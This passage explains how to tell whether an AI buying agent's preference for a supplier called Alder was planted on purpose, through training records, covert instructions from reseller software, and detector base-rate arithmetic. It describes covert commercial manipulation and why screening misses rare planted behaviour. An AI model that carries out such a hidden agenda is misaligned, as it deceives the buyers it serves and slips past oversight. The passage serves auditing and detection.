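Only the last row of the table mentions intention, because the other tests measure how a model behaves, not why somebody trained it that way. Evidence of intention has to come from the developer's records. The most useful are the sources of the training data, the code that calculated rewards, saved checkpoints, and a log of who changed what. Checkpoints can date the preference to a particular stage of training, and the log can show whose data or code was added then. Payments or messages from a company connected with Alder would then be better evidence of intention than any further measurement of the model.

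The experiments by Parikh and by Song and colleagues show that the absence of Alder's name from the training data would not rule out that someone deliberately trained the agent to prefer Alder. They also show that a reward could favour Alder without anyone having intended it.

A planted preference may also lie outside the weights. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, describe ten kinds of hidden intention, meaning a covert agenda in a model's answers. One is commercial manipulation, such as recommending a sponsor's products without saying so. They reproduced all ten with unmodified models by adding software that recognised certain topics and instructed the model accordingly. A company that resells an agent could favour Alder in this way, and the manufacturer would never see the instruction. The preference would depend on Alder's name and would be missing from other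 vendors' agents, just as if it had been trained in. Running the same model without the reseller's software would show that the preference came from the software.

Srivastav and colleagues also explain why the manufacturer shouldn't expect to find such behaviour by screening all its orders. They tested simple classifiers and AI judges on answers that openly showed the hidden intention, which should be the easiest case. The classifiers often failed when the intention appeared in an unfamiliar setting. More generally, the researchers conclude that audits of rare behaviour work only if false alarms are extremely uncommon.

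Rarity causes the same difficulty here as it did for a small context share. Suppose a hidden intention affects one order in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of those orders but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 orders, it would find 90 real cases and raise about 2,000 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than about one in 1,100 unaffected orders.

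The manufacturer avoids this problem when it starts from one suspicious order, because it can repeat that order hundreds of times and change one thing each time. But it will look closely only at orders that seem odd. A preference that changes the choice to Alder once in 1,000 orders, and only when the offers are nearly equal, would probably never give it a reason to investigate.
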